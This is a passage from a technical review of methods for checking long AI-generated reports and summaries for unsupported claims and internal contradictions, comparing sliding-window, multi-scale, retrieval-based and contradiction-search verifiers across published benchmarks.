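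*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) studied consistency as one of eight aspects of a report's logic. Four language models wrote reports answering questions from existing research benchmarks and from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. Three trained annotators compared each of 1,572 pairs of reports on the same question, using guidance written for that pair. For internal consistency, they judged which report better kept its definitions, premises and figures compatible throughout.

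The annotators agreed less about consistency than about any other aspect. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42 for consistency and between 0.68 and 0.78 for the other seven aspects. One possible reason is that contradictions are easy to miss in a long report, so annotators noticed different ones. Another is that most reports were about equally consistent, leaving few clear differences to agree on. The scores fit both explanations. The annotators compared reports instead of listing errors, so the benchmark doesn't record how many contradictions each report contains or how far apart the contradictory statements are.

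One of its examples shows that distance is not always what makes a contradiction hard to find. A report on household wealth in China placed 1% of households in the upper middle class, 10% in the ordinary middle class, 45% in a moderately prosperous group, and 25% in the four poorest groups. It also placed about 80 million households at subsistence level, which is another 25%, since the report equated 1% with 3.2 million households. These shares add up to 106%, even without the richest group.

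No two of these figures conflict. The error appears only when someone adds them all up, so this is split evidence, even though the figures may all be on one page. A checker could find the error only if its window held the complete list. A method that compares statements two at a time would miss it however close together the figures were.

Ma and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent, which agrees with the growth of errors in longer stories. But they derived their consistency scores from the number of contradictions in a report, apparently without adjusting for length. A long report would then score lower than a short one even if both had the same number of contradictions per page.

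### Unsupported statements near the end of summaries

Errors may also be more common in some parts of a generated text than in others. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) examined where summaries depart from their sources. They had four small models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with the longer summaries reaching up to 30% of the source's length. They split each summary into five equal parts, broke its sentences into claims, and scored how well the source supported each claim.

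In long summaries of Wikipedia articles by Llama 3.1 8B, average support was 0.73 to 0.77 in the first fifth and 0.58 to 0.69 in the last fifth, depending on the length of the source. Support also declined in summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Mistral 7B was an exception, since the last fifth of its summaries scored at least as high as the average of the other four fifths at six of the eight source lengths.

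Yang and colleagues considered whether the decline occurs because summaries put the most important and best-supported material first. Human-written summaries of news articles didn't support this explanation, since their scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end. The researchers also found that Llama's attention to its own earlier output increased when it wrote its last sentence, while Mistral's changed little. This fits the idea that a model drifts away from its source as it writes, but a comparison of two models can't establish the cause. Summarising the source in pieces and merging the results cut the last fifth's shortfall, relative to the rest of the summary, from 10.3 points to 2.0.

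The scoring method may account for part of the decline. It keeps only the highest entailment score from any one piece of the source, so it penalises true claims whose evidence is spread across several pieces. Summaries often end with general statements of this kind.

The pattern may also be limited to longer outputs. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of generated texts, although it cites three earlier studies that did. Its texts were generally much shorter, and it classified texts with more than about a dozen claims as long.

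A claim's position in the summary doesn't affect source checking with a sliding window, but it could matter a great deal for checking internal consistency. A statement 90% of the way through a text can conflict with something almost anywhere before it. If the earlier fact is equally likely to be anywhere before the statement, the average gap is 45% of the text.

However, a statement the source doesn't support may not contradict anything else in the summary, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the summaries' statements with each other. In ConStory-Bench, the mean positions of contradictions other than perspective errors were between 34% and 49% of the way through the story, so they were not concentrated near the end. The later of two randomly chosen points would be 67% of the way through on average. Either the models contradicted themselves unusually early, or the checker found fewer of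 the contradictions that came late.

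## Experiments that change how much text the verifier sees

To find out how many errors a verifier misses when it reads only part of a text, researchers can vary how much text it sees and compare its verdicts. The number can't be worked out from the distance between relevant passages alone. Several studies come close to such a comparison, but most also change something else, such as the model or the way the program splits an answer into claims. They all test source checking, so their results apply only indirectly to contradictions within one generated text.

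Most of these experiments report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number between 0 and 1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R). The score is low if either P or R is low.

### A verifier that lost half the source

In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu and colleagues compared a verifier that can read about 32,000 tokens with one that can read about 8,000. They took stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, had a language model write responses from them, and planted errors in half the responses. The test set has 337 samples averaging about 17,500 tokens. Each verifier labels every token of the response as supported or unsupported. The 32,000-token verifier had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50, while the 8,000-token verifier had a recall of 0.06 and an F1 of 0.10.

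The shorter verifier did not use a sliding window. The program truncated 95% of its samples, and an average document lost more than half its text. Liu and colleagues attribute the low recall to evidence that lay beyond the cut.

That explanation doesn't fit the results well. A planted error has no support anywhere in the source, so it should still look unsupported when half the source is missing. Truncation should mainly cause false alarms, because the support for true statements may have been removed. But the shorter verifier flagged very few statements, true or false. Its precision, calculated from its recall and F1, was roughly 0.5, about the same as the longer verifier's 0.46.

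Truncation may instead have removed the response. The response comes last in the input, after the source and the question, so a program that cuts the end of an overlong input removes the response first and leaves the verifier nothing to label. The verifier could then find errors only in the 5% of samples that fitted. If those samples contained 5% of the errors and the verifier found them all, its recall would be 0.05, close to the reported figure. For this explanation to hold, the verifier would need to have been unusually accurate on those samples, or the samples would need to contain more than their share of errors. Either is possible, because only about eight of them had errors.

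The developers' example code doesn't settle the matter. The code in *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector*, llm-semantic-router's online description of the longer verifier, joins the source, question and answer into one string. With the usual settings, the software would cut off the end of that string, losing the answer. The code in *ModernBERT-32K Hallucination Detector with Early Exit Adapters*, llm-semantic-router's description of a companion model, passes the source and response separately, so the software would shorten whichever is longer, normally the source.

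The two verifiers are also different models. LettuceDetect, which has the shorter context window, scored higher than the longer-context verifier on short texts, with a token-level F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.53, so weaker general quality doesn't explain its sharp drop in performance on long ones. A fairer test would run the longer-context verifier twice, once on the full source and once on a shortened source, keeping the response intact.

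Even if the response survived truncation, the experiment would show only how much truncation degrades verification. Liu and colleagues argue that checking in chunks fails when evidence spans several sections, but they did not test chunked checking here. Three windows of 8,000 tokens would cover almost any document in the set. By their timings, reading three of these windows takes about 33 milliseconds, while one reading of 24,000 tokens takes 63.

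### A long limit with a short reach

A second experiment in *Fast and Faithful* tested how far apart two passages can be before the encoder stops connecting them. The researchers extended ModernBERT's input limit from 8,192 tokens to 32,768 by rescaling how it represents word positions. They then trained it on long texts in the ordinary way, by hiding some of the words and having it predict them.

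Training a model to guess hidden words does little to teach it to use distant text, because most hidden words are easy to guess from the words beside them. This training can even overwrite long-distance connections that the model learned earlier. Researchers tested this by hiding a word that the model could recover only from evidence elsewhere in the text. After ordinary training, accuracy was high at short distances but dropped sharply once the evidence was more than about 1,000 tokens away.

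The researchers then changed which words they hid, choosing words in the second half of a text that also appeared in the first half, so the model had to look back to the earlier mention. They also penalised changes to the weights that mattered most in the original model. Trained this way, the model retrieved words reliably at distances up to about 2,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens or more, both versions struggled, although each could accept inputs eight times that long.

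A related encoder from the same team has an even sharper limit. vLLM Semantic Router's *mmBERT-32K-YaRN* reports 100% accuracy at every tested distance up to 2,048 tokens and 0% at 4,096 and 8,192. The model also predicted words perfectly in every part of a 16,000-token text, but that test didn't require distant evidence. A developer who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the model could use its whole input.

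In the verification task, the response comes after the source, and less than a quarter of an average source is within 4,000 tokens of the response. The last stage of training probably did little to help the verifier use more distant text, because the main dataset for that stage, RAGTruth, contains no document longer than 2,632 tokens. Yet the verifier found 55% of the planted errors. It may have learned to use more distant evidence than the word test suggests, or it may have detected some planted errors from their wording. Running it on the responses without the source would help to distinguish these explanations.

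### Evidence surrounded by irrelevant text

Large language models can usually connect passages much farther apart than these small encoders can, but irrelevant text can still lower their accuracy. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models a claim and all the evidence needed to judge it. They then padded the evidence with unrelated text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and placed the evidence at 11 positions, from the beginning to the end.

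This design keeps the evidence constant and in one block, so only the surrounding text changes. The table gives accuracy for three of the models on FEVEROUS, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, where guessing would score about 0.50. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim only | Claim and evidence, no filler | Evidence at start | Evidence in middle | Evidence at end |
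|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 |

When the evidence was in the middle of the input, Qwen2.5-7B did no better than when it had no evidence and relied on what it had learned in training. At the worst length, its performance was close to chance. The two larger models' performance dropped much less, and at some lengths it didn't drop at all.

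Across the models, accuracy fell on average as the input got longer, but there were exceptions, so it is unsafe to predict a particular model's accuracy from input length. Qwen3-32B, for example, did worst at about 4,000 tokens and often did best at 16,000.

Like Khan and T's scan, these results favour short windows. The smallest model in the table would need a very short one, since it scored about 19 points lower with even 2,000 tokens of text when the evidence was in the middle. But the filler was unusually easy to ignore. In a real contract, the clauses around the relevant one use the same terms and concern the same parties, so a verifier could mistake them for evidence. Because the evidence was always in one block, the experiment also could not show how much windowing harms verification by separating two needed passages.

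### Checking windows first and the whole source second

A program can try to get both benefits by checking windows and then reading the full source. Yu and colleagues do this in RT4CHART, the system behind the free-trial example. The prompt for the second check, against the full source, depends on the verdict from the windows. If no window settled the claim, the verifier searches the full source without a hint. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt identifies that window, and the verifier checks whether the rest of the source changes the verdict. The verifier must find its evidence again in the full source rather than reuse the first verdict. The program flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted or unsupported.

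On the 408 answers in RAGTruth++, the full system had an F1 of 0.776, compared with 0.424 for the best of four earlier detectors, a commercial one by Vectara. Most of this lead doesn't depend on windows. GPT-4o mini, the language model that Yu and colleagues used as the verifier, scored 0.727 when they gave it the whole source and the whole answer in one prompt.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
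|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer against whole source, one prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| Separate claims against windows | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| Separate claims against windows, then whole source | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |

Splitting the answer into claims and checking them against windows raised F1 by 0.013, and the second reading raised it by 0.036. The first gain could be chance, because F1 had a standard deviation of 0.014 when Yu and colleagues ran the full system three times.

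Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that local checking provides most of the benefit. They base this on a different measure, how accurately a system marks the faulty words in an answer. The full system scored 0.404 and the single prompt 0.081. Windows may not be the cause of this large difference. Each claim comes from a known sentence of the answer, so the program can trace a bad verdict to that sentence however much of the source the verifier has read. Checking separate claims against the whole source, without windows, would show how much the windows contribute, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

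The second reading helped less on RAGTruth-Enhance, a larger set of 2,675 answers that Yu and colleagues partly re-annotated. Recall rose from 0.881 to 0.920, but precision fell from 0.811 to 0.781, leaving F1 at 0.845. F1 for identifying claims as unsupported, however, rose by 0.205. Much of the second reading's effect on this set may therefore have been to correct the error type assigned to answers that the sliding-window check had already flagged.

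The same dataset provides a rare test of window size. The table adds the number of windows each setting would need for a 60-sentence source.

| Window length | Overlap | Windows for 60 sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 0.636 | 0.895 | 0.743 |
| 15 | 5 | 6 | 0.679 | 0.907 | 0.777 |
| 25 | 10 | 4 | 0.772 | 0.921 | 0.840 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 0.768 | 0.904 | 0.830 |
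| 35 | 10 | 2 | 0.771 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| 35 | 5 | 2 | 0.778 | 0.909 | 0.838 |

Recall barely changes, so nearly all the difference is in false alarms, which are most common with the shortest windows. More overlap made the results for 15-sentence windows worse, which suggests that split evidence isn't the main cause of these false alarms, though it could cause some. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which extra windows create more chances for the verifier to make a mistake and more places where a rule is cut off from its exception. The second reading evidently didn't correct all these errors.

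The choice of language model mattered more than the second reading. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 throughout the system, F1 rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance. GLM-4.7 flagged more answers on both and found at least 98% of the faulty ones, but with lower precision.

All of this evidence comes from short sources. Assuming 20 words a sentence, the longest document in RAGTruth has about 100 sentences, and Yu and colleagues describe typical sources as dozens of sentences long, so a 25-sentence window covers at least a quarter of any source and often half. The experiment can't show how windows perform on a forty-page report, where the same window would cover 2.5% of the text.

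### Combining the windows before the verdict

Instead of judging each window and then combining the verdicts, a program can combine the windows first and give one verdict. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, a different group, Liu and colleagues, built such a system from an encoder with a 512-token limit. It works in four steps:

1. The program cuts the source and the response into pieces of fixed length.
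2. The encoder turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. An attention layer compares all the vectors with each other and learns which ones matter for the verdict.
4. The program merges the vectors into one and classifies the whole response as faulty or sound.

In principle, this allows two distant passages to affect the same verdict. But the encoder compresses each piece before comparing it with the others and without access to the response, so it may lose a number or date that matters only because of something in the response.

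Liu and colleagues tested the system on book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens, with expert summaries averaging 505 tokens. In about half the summaries, GPT-4o had either added an invented sentence or rewritten a sentence to contradict the original. They trained the system on 5,653 such summaries and tested it on another 950.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Summaries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
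| Combined pieces | 54.5% | 73.2% | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole chapter and summary | 53.1% | 78.7% | 0.79 |
| RefChecker, separate claims with GPT-4o mini | 52.1% | 51.2% | 0.15 |
| AlignScore | 50.1% | 60.0% | 1.4 |
| Longformer | 47.9% | 87.5% | 18.2 |

None of these methods did well. Since 52% of the test summaries were faulty, a program that flagged every summary would have a precision of 52% and a recall of 100%.

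The combined system looked better on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries that a method flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. It scored 67.2%, GPT-4o mini scored 57.4%, and guessing would score 50%. But the precision and recall in the table imply a balanced accuracy of only about 54% for the combined system. The two results may come from different cut-off scores, and only the 67.2% result supports the conclusion that the method clearly works.

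RefChecker used the same language model as the GPT-4o mini baseline but checked claims one at a time. It took about five times as long and found far fewer of the faulty summaries. Splitting text into claims therefore doesn't reliably improve checking, though it may have helped in Yu and colleagues' system.

The combined system may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's sentences. The researchers found that planting errors made the summaries slightly more predictable, on average, to another language model. They took this as a sign that the altered summaries were fluent, but it could also give a trained classifier a clue unrelated to the source, which the untrained methods in the comparison could not have learned.

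### Windows of several sizes

A short window leaves out evidence, while a long one includes more irrelevant text. Oukelmoun and colleagues try to avoid choosing between them with HallDetect, which checks claims against pieces of text in five sizes. In a 40-sentence article, the pieces range from groups of three sentences to the whole text. For each claim, HallDetect subtracts the highest contradiction score from the highest support score across all the pieces. If the result for any claim is zero or less, it flags the whole response. Otherwise, it combines the results with a geometric mean, which a single weak claim can pull down sharply.

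The baseline below is the same verifier reading the whole source and the whole response once. HallDetect's scores are ranges because the researchers used three language models to extract the claims.

| Test | F1, one reading | F1, HallDetect |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (QAGS-CNN/DM) | 0.638 | 0.734–0.771 |
| Summaries with planted errors (FalseSum) | 0.465 | 0.678–0.731 |
| Dialogue summaries (TofuEval) | 0.286 | 0.333–0.362 |
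| Biomedical answers (PubMedQA) | 0.429 | 0.455–0.672 |

A single reading found 52% of the faulty news summaries, while HallDetect found 96–100%. HallDetect's precision was much lower, at 0.58–0.64 compared with 0.83 for the single reading. This is expected from a rule that gives contradictions so much weight, because each repeated check is another chance to flag a summary, correctly or not.

High recall is also easy to achieve in this test. SelfCheck, a baseline that measures how much a summary differs from five others generated from the same article, found 99.7% of the faulty summaries in one run. Its F1 was 0.725, slightly below HallDetect's 0.771 in the same setting.

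Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of splitting articles into pieces from that of splitting responses into claims, because the single-reading baseline did neither. Truncation may also have weakened that baseline. The news articles are 700–800 words long, or about 1,000 tokens, and the researchers' settings allow truncation of long inputs. If the verifier had the 512-token limit usual for this kind of encoder, the single reading covered only about half of each article.

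The same limit would prevent the method from working on much longer texts. HallDetect makes at most 16 pieces at one size, and the average source length in *Fast and Faithful* is 17,500 tokens, so even the smallest pieces of such a source would be about 1,100 tokens. A verifier limited to 512 tokens would miss more than half of each piece. Longer documents would require more pieces or a verifier with a larger limit.

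### When the missing text is in the answer

Another weakness comes from the response rather than the source. HallDetect copies claims verbatim, including their pronouns. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns separated from the names they refer to as the main bottleneck, because they lead the verifier to report contradictions that don't exist.

Such a verifier can have the whole source and still lack the sentence that shows what a claim refers to. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that compares two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, then states, "Its body is made of titanium". According to the product specifications, this is true of one phone and false of the other. The verifier needs the preceding sentences of the answer to determine which phone the claim is about.

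Yin and colleagues trained a verifier that receives the source, the sentence to judge, and every sentence before it in the response. They tested it on sentences that can't be understood alone, taken from summaries of interviews and council meetings and from RAGTruth. They also had GPT-5 rewrite each sentence to name everything it referred to. The table gives F1 scores for the council meetings, averaged over the verdict categories and multiplied by 100.

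| Verifier | Text it receives from the response | Original sentences | Rewritten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearCheck-8B | One sentence | 68.4 | 68.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | One sentence | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Reasoning-CV-8B | One sentence | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| HallOumi-8B | Whole response | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| ContextCheck | The sentence and those before it | 95.0 | 93.5 |

ContextCheck scores far higher than the other verifiers, but missing context explains little of its lead. If unresolved words such as "its" had caused the other verifiers' failures, rewriting the sentences should have helped considerably. The rewriting raised MiniCheck's score by about three points and left the other two single-sentence verifiers about the same or slightly worse.

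Training and testing ContextCheck without the preceding sentences gives a better estimate. Yin and colleagues did this under a stricter rule, which counts a verdict as correct only if the verifier judges both the original and the rewritten sentence correctly. The score fell from 92.2 to 88.6 on the council meetings, and from 88.0 to 83.7 on the interviews for a version that writes out its reasoning. Both drops were about four points, and even without the preceding sentences ContextCheck scored well above the other trained verifiers.

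ContextCheck's training data probably explains much of the rest. Three language models labelled the training sentences from interviews and meetings, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. For the test sentences, they added GPT-5 to the panel and kept only those on which all four agreed. ContextCheck therefore learned from examples much like those in its test, while the other verifiers did not. Requiring agreement also removes the sentences that are hardest for language models to judge.

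Including the preceding sentences adds little time when responses are short. ContextCheck took 317 seconds to judge 623 sentences from the interview summaries. A program that first replaced pronouns with names and then ran ClearCheck took 340 seconds and scored 19 points lower. But these summaries had at most seven sentences, so whatever a pronoun referred to was always close by. In a forty-page report, a claim on page 40 might depend on a term defined on page 3, and including everything before the claim would mean giving the verifier nearly the whole report for each such claim.

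## Finding evidence by meaning instead of position

A sliding window selects text by its position, so a check either never compares distant passages or has to scan the whole document for every claim. Retrieval-based checking instead searches the whole document for the sentences closest in meaning to each claim and gives only those to the verifier. In the Leeds example, a search for sentences like the one about the plant's output in 2021 would probably return the one about its closure in 2019, even though it is 37 pages away, because both concern the same plant.

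### How the search and the score work

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, set out a procedure of this kind for checking summaries against long sources. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The check has five steps:

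1. The program computes an embedding for the claim and for every sentence of the source.
2. It ranks the source sentences by their cosine similarity to the claim and keeps the top K.
3. It adds the w sentences on either side of each, which gives K snippets of up to 2w + 1 sentences.
4. The verifier scores the claim against each snippet separately.
5. The highest of these scores becomes the claim's score.

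If the retrieved sentences are at positions i₁ to i_K, and M(c, t) is the verifier's score for claim c given text t, then:

score(c) = the maximum, over k = 1 to K, of M(c, sentences i_k − w to i_k + w)

A summary's score is the mean of its sentence scores. Bishop and colleagues use K = 3 and w = 1, so the verifier reads at most nine source sentences for each claim.

For the forty-page report with 1,000 claims, this takes 3,000 verdicts, compared with 66,000 for a full scan. The program also has to compare the embeddings, but that takes far less work than running a verifier. When the program searches the same text it is checking, it must exclude the claim's own sentence, which would otherwise always rank first.

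Fewer verdicts also mean fewer chances for a mistake. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, an unsupported claim has a 3% chance of being wrongly accepted by at least one of three verdicts, compared with 48% for 66. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the search picks the sentences that most resemble the claim, which are the easiest to mistake for support.

### Agreement with human judges

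Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore as their verifier. It measures the probability that a language model assigns to the claim's wording, given a source text. They compared its scores with human judgments of summaries of scientific papers, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| Test set | Text the human judges read | Truncated source | Retrieved snippets |
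|---|---|---|---|
| LongSciVerify, medical papers | Two snippets per sentence | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| LongSciVerify, physics and other papers | Two snippets per sentence | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| LongEval, medical papers | Whole paper | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The large gains come from tests that favour retrieval. For each summary sentence, the LongSciVerify judges read only the two snippets of the paper that an embedding search had ranked as most similar, and decided whether these supported it. If the support was elsewhere in the paper, the judges and the program would both have called the sentence unsupported. The LongEval judges considered the whole paper, and the gain was only 0.07, on 40 summaries. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, scored 0.26 on the same set, almost as high as retrieval.

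The same problem affects a comparison between retrieval and a full scan, which scored every source sentence with one neighbour on each side, equivalent to a sliding window of three sentences with a stride of one. On LongSciVerify, the scan's correlation was 0.575, slightly below the 0.610 for the top three snippets, but it might have done better if the judges had read the whole papers. The difference in speed is more reliable. For 15 samples, the scan took about two minutes and retrieval took eight seconds.

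*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reports by automated research systems, gives a better idea of what retrieval can lose. Its verifier, GPT-5-mini, checked claims against the web pages that a report cites, using either the whole page or only the two most relevant chunks of about 1,000 tokens each. Retrieval cut the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $3.46 to $0.95, but F1 fell from 0.916 to 0.873.

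Two people checked these claims against the sources and labelled 82 supported and 5 unsupported. The F1 scores imply that the verifier accepted 71 of the supported claims when it read whole pages and 65 when it read retrieved chunks, along with two unsupported claims in each case. The additional errors with retrieval were therefore supported claims judged unsupported, although a difference of six claims is too small to establish a rate.

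### Evidence found but judged separately

Even a perfect search doesn't solve the problem of split evidence. In the free-trial example, the verifier needs sentences 0, 1 and 3 to confirm that verified new users can extend the trial once, by seven days. Suppose the search ranks exactly those three highest. With one neighbour on each side, the snippets are sentences 0–1, 0–2 and 2–3. No snippet contains all three necessary sentences, so an accurate verifier gives every snippet a low score, and the highest score is therefore low too.

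Adding a second neighbour would fix this tiny example, because the snippet around sentence 1 would then cover the whole source. If the sentences were pages apart, a second neighbour wouldn't help, and the program would have to join the snippets before passing them to the verifier.

As a first step, Schuster and colleagues used SeNtLI, their entailment model, to rank sentences by how strongly they support or contradict a claim, instead of by how similar they are to it. They did this because a sentence such as "We discuss later whether the Leeds plant closed" closely resembles a claim about the closure but doesn't settle it.

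On the non-disclosure agreements in ContractNLI, each method retrieved enough sentences to find 80% of the evidence. Of the sentences SeNtLI retrieved, 41% were evidence, compared with 31% for the best embedding model and 6% for a method that matched words. But SeNtLI has to judge every sentence in the source, so it makes no fewer judgments than a full scan.

The program then joins the sentences that most strongly support the claim with those that most strongly contradict it, and SeNtLI checks the claim against the combined text. With five sentences of each kind, F1 averaged over supported and contradicted claims rose from 0.415 to 0.528, and F1 for contradicted claims alone rose from 0.257 to 0.404.

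Split evidence may account for only part of this gain, because reading both kinds of sentence together also lets the model discount a sentence it had wrongly scored as support. When Schuster and colleagues trained SeNtLI on contracts as well, joint reading added almost nothing, and with five sentences of each kind it lowered F1 slightly.

Joining passages also can't recover evidence that the first step discarded. If a sentence on page 12 identifies the northern site as the Leeds plant, it doesn't by itself support or contradict a claim about the Leeds plant's output in 2021, so it would rank low by entailment. A similarity search would probably find that sentence because it names the plant, but might miss the sentence about the northern site closing in 2019.

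A commercial system shows how easily a design can find several passages and then judge them apart. Gerner and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *ORION Grounded in Context*, describe a method that builds a separate set of evidence for each claim:

1. The program splits the answer into claims of up to 60 tokens.
2. A small classifier removes text that makes no factual statement, such as greetings and titles.
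3. The program cuts the source into chunks small enough for several to fit into the verifier's 512 tokens with the claim.
4. It retrieves the chunks most relevant to each claim, choosing their number according to the claim's length.
5. The verifier estimates the probability that each chunk entails the claim.
6. The program combines these probabilities, giving more weight to negative results.

The chunks are small enough for the verifier to read together, but in the published procedure it scores them one at a time. Evidence split across chunks would therefore still lead to false "unsupported" verdicts.

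On RAGTruth, this method had an F1 of 0.72. The company's current version, which adds a proprietary verifier and other undisclosed improvements, scored 0.83. The best system in the comparison scored 0.84, but it was larger and had been trained on RAGTruth. These results are little evidence of how the method performs on long documents, because RAGTruth's sources are short. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that the 512-token limit forces them to retrieve few chunks, which makes them more likely to miss the right one, especially in noisy real-world data.

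### Wider snippets and broad claims

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* varies the number of neighbours, w, for six verifiers. The texts are European human-rights judgments, science-fiction stories and sets of computer-science papers. Each cell in the table gives the average score for w = 0, 1 and 2, meaning snippets of one, three and five sentences.

| Verifier | Legal judgments | Fiction | Sets of papers |
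|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36, 0.52, 0.64 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 | 0.15, 0.21, 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47, 0.53, 0.60 | 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.15 |
| SummaC, simple average | 0.36, 0.38, 0.39 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.18, 0.20 |
| SummaC, learned rule | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.22, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.22, 0.23, 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.81, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.67, 0.68, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 |
| BARTScore | 0.15, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 |

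Wider snippets raised most scores, but higher scores may not mean more accurate verdicts. The study had no human judgments of these summaries, and extra text gives a verifier more chances to find support, real or mistaken.

The fiction scores are the easiest to interpret because experts wrote those summaries, so most of their statements are presumably true. MiniCheck's average score of 0.11 with single sentences suggests that it found no support for most of them. The rise to 0.19 with five-sentence snippets was probably an improvement, but MiniCheck still seems to have found no support for most of the true statements.

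MiniCheck's slight fall of 0.02 on sets of papers is harder to explain. The sentences around a match may have been irrelevant, but MiniCheck scored so low on these sets that the change means little.

The study also examines whether verifiers have more trouble with broad claims. It measures breadth as a claim's average cosine similarity to all n sentences of the source:

breadth(c) = (1/n) × the sum, over i = 1 to n, of cos(c, sentence i)

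A statement such as "the proceedings were unfair throughout" resembles dozens of sentences in a judgment, but no single sentence proves it. A program with K = 3 picks three of these sentences, each of which supports only part of the claim.

Scores for legal judgments and fiction fell as claims became broader, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore. For sets of papers, several verifiers gave broader claims higher scores. One likely reason is that different papers repeat the same general statement, so a single sentence can support the whole claim.

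These patterns fit the idea that broad claims depend on scattered evidence. But the study had no human labels, so broad claims may also have been wrong more often, in which case a lower score would be correct.

Retrieval can also make a score depend on a claim's wording. In the same study, GPT-4o reworded summaries in ways meant to preserve their meaning, but the scores still changed. UniEval did especially poorly on statements reworded as logically equivalent negatives. The program ran a new search for each reworded sentence, so some scores may have changed because the search returned different snippets, not because the same text was judged differently.

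### Claims without citations

In a research report, the evidence for a claim is usually in an outside document, and a checker first has to work out which one. Reports don't repeat a citation after every sentence. One sentence might cite a source for the efficiency of a new solar cell, and the next might explain the improvement without a citation. A checker that tests only cited sentences would skip the explanation.

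Han and colleagues trace claims that lack their own citation back to earlier citations in the report. A language model reads the full report and extracts the claims from 20 sentences at a time. It sorts them into those with their own citation, those that depend on a citation elsewhere in the report, and those with no outside source to check. For a claim that depends on an earlier sentence, the model identifies that sentence and assigns its citations to the claim. A verifier then checks whether the cited documents support the claim.

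In the reports studied, only 62.5% of the checkable claims had their own citation. Tracing raised the share the program could check to about 91%.

They also compared tracing with a simpler method that collects every citation within a window centred on the claim. The table shows how well each method recovered the citations that experts linked to 131 claims.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
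| Tracing by meaning | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Window of size 5 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Window of size 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Window of size 15 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

Han and colleagues prefer tracing for its precision, but their own reasoning favours the wider windows. They point out that a wrongly inherited citation does little harm, because the verifier still has to find support in the cited document. A missing citation does more harm, since it can leave a true claim looking unsupported. The widest window may therefore produce better verdicts, although it costs more and gives the verifier more chances to find support by mistake. (*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for research systems, uses a window of size 1 for its measure of claim coverage.)

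Sliding windows work well for checking cited claims because writers usually put a citation close to the sentences that depend on it. Contradictory statements can be far apart, so windows can miss them. Tracing wouldn't find them either, because it checks each claim against its own sources, and different sources can support incompatible claims.

### Why contradictions are hard to find by similarity

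A direct contradiction is usually very similar to the claim it contradicts. "The Leeds plant closed in 2019" and "The Leeds plant closed in 2021" differ only in the year. This similarity helps a search find the contradiction but can't distinguish contradiction from agreement.

Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, explain why high similarity cannot reliably signal contradiction. If it did, a claim and its paraphrase would both be close to any sentence that contradicts them. They would then also be close to each other, so the search would treat them as contradictory although they agree.

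Banerjee and Usbeck built a test from 1,966 pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit. Each query paraphrased one sentence in a pair, and the search had to rank the other, contradictory sentence above the original. Ordinary cosine similarity succeeded on 1.2% of queries. An earlier method from *SparseCL* (2024), which trains special embeddings for contradictions, succeeded on 12.1%. Banerjee and Usbeck's method, MOLDCAST, succeeded on 39.9%.

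MOLDCAST describes each sentence with several lists of numbers, called values, and adds a "clash" score to the cosine similarity. With n values, the clash is:

clash(q, d) = (1/n) × the sum, over j = 1 to n, of a_j(q) × a_j(d) × ‖v_j(q) − v_j(d)‖²

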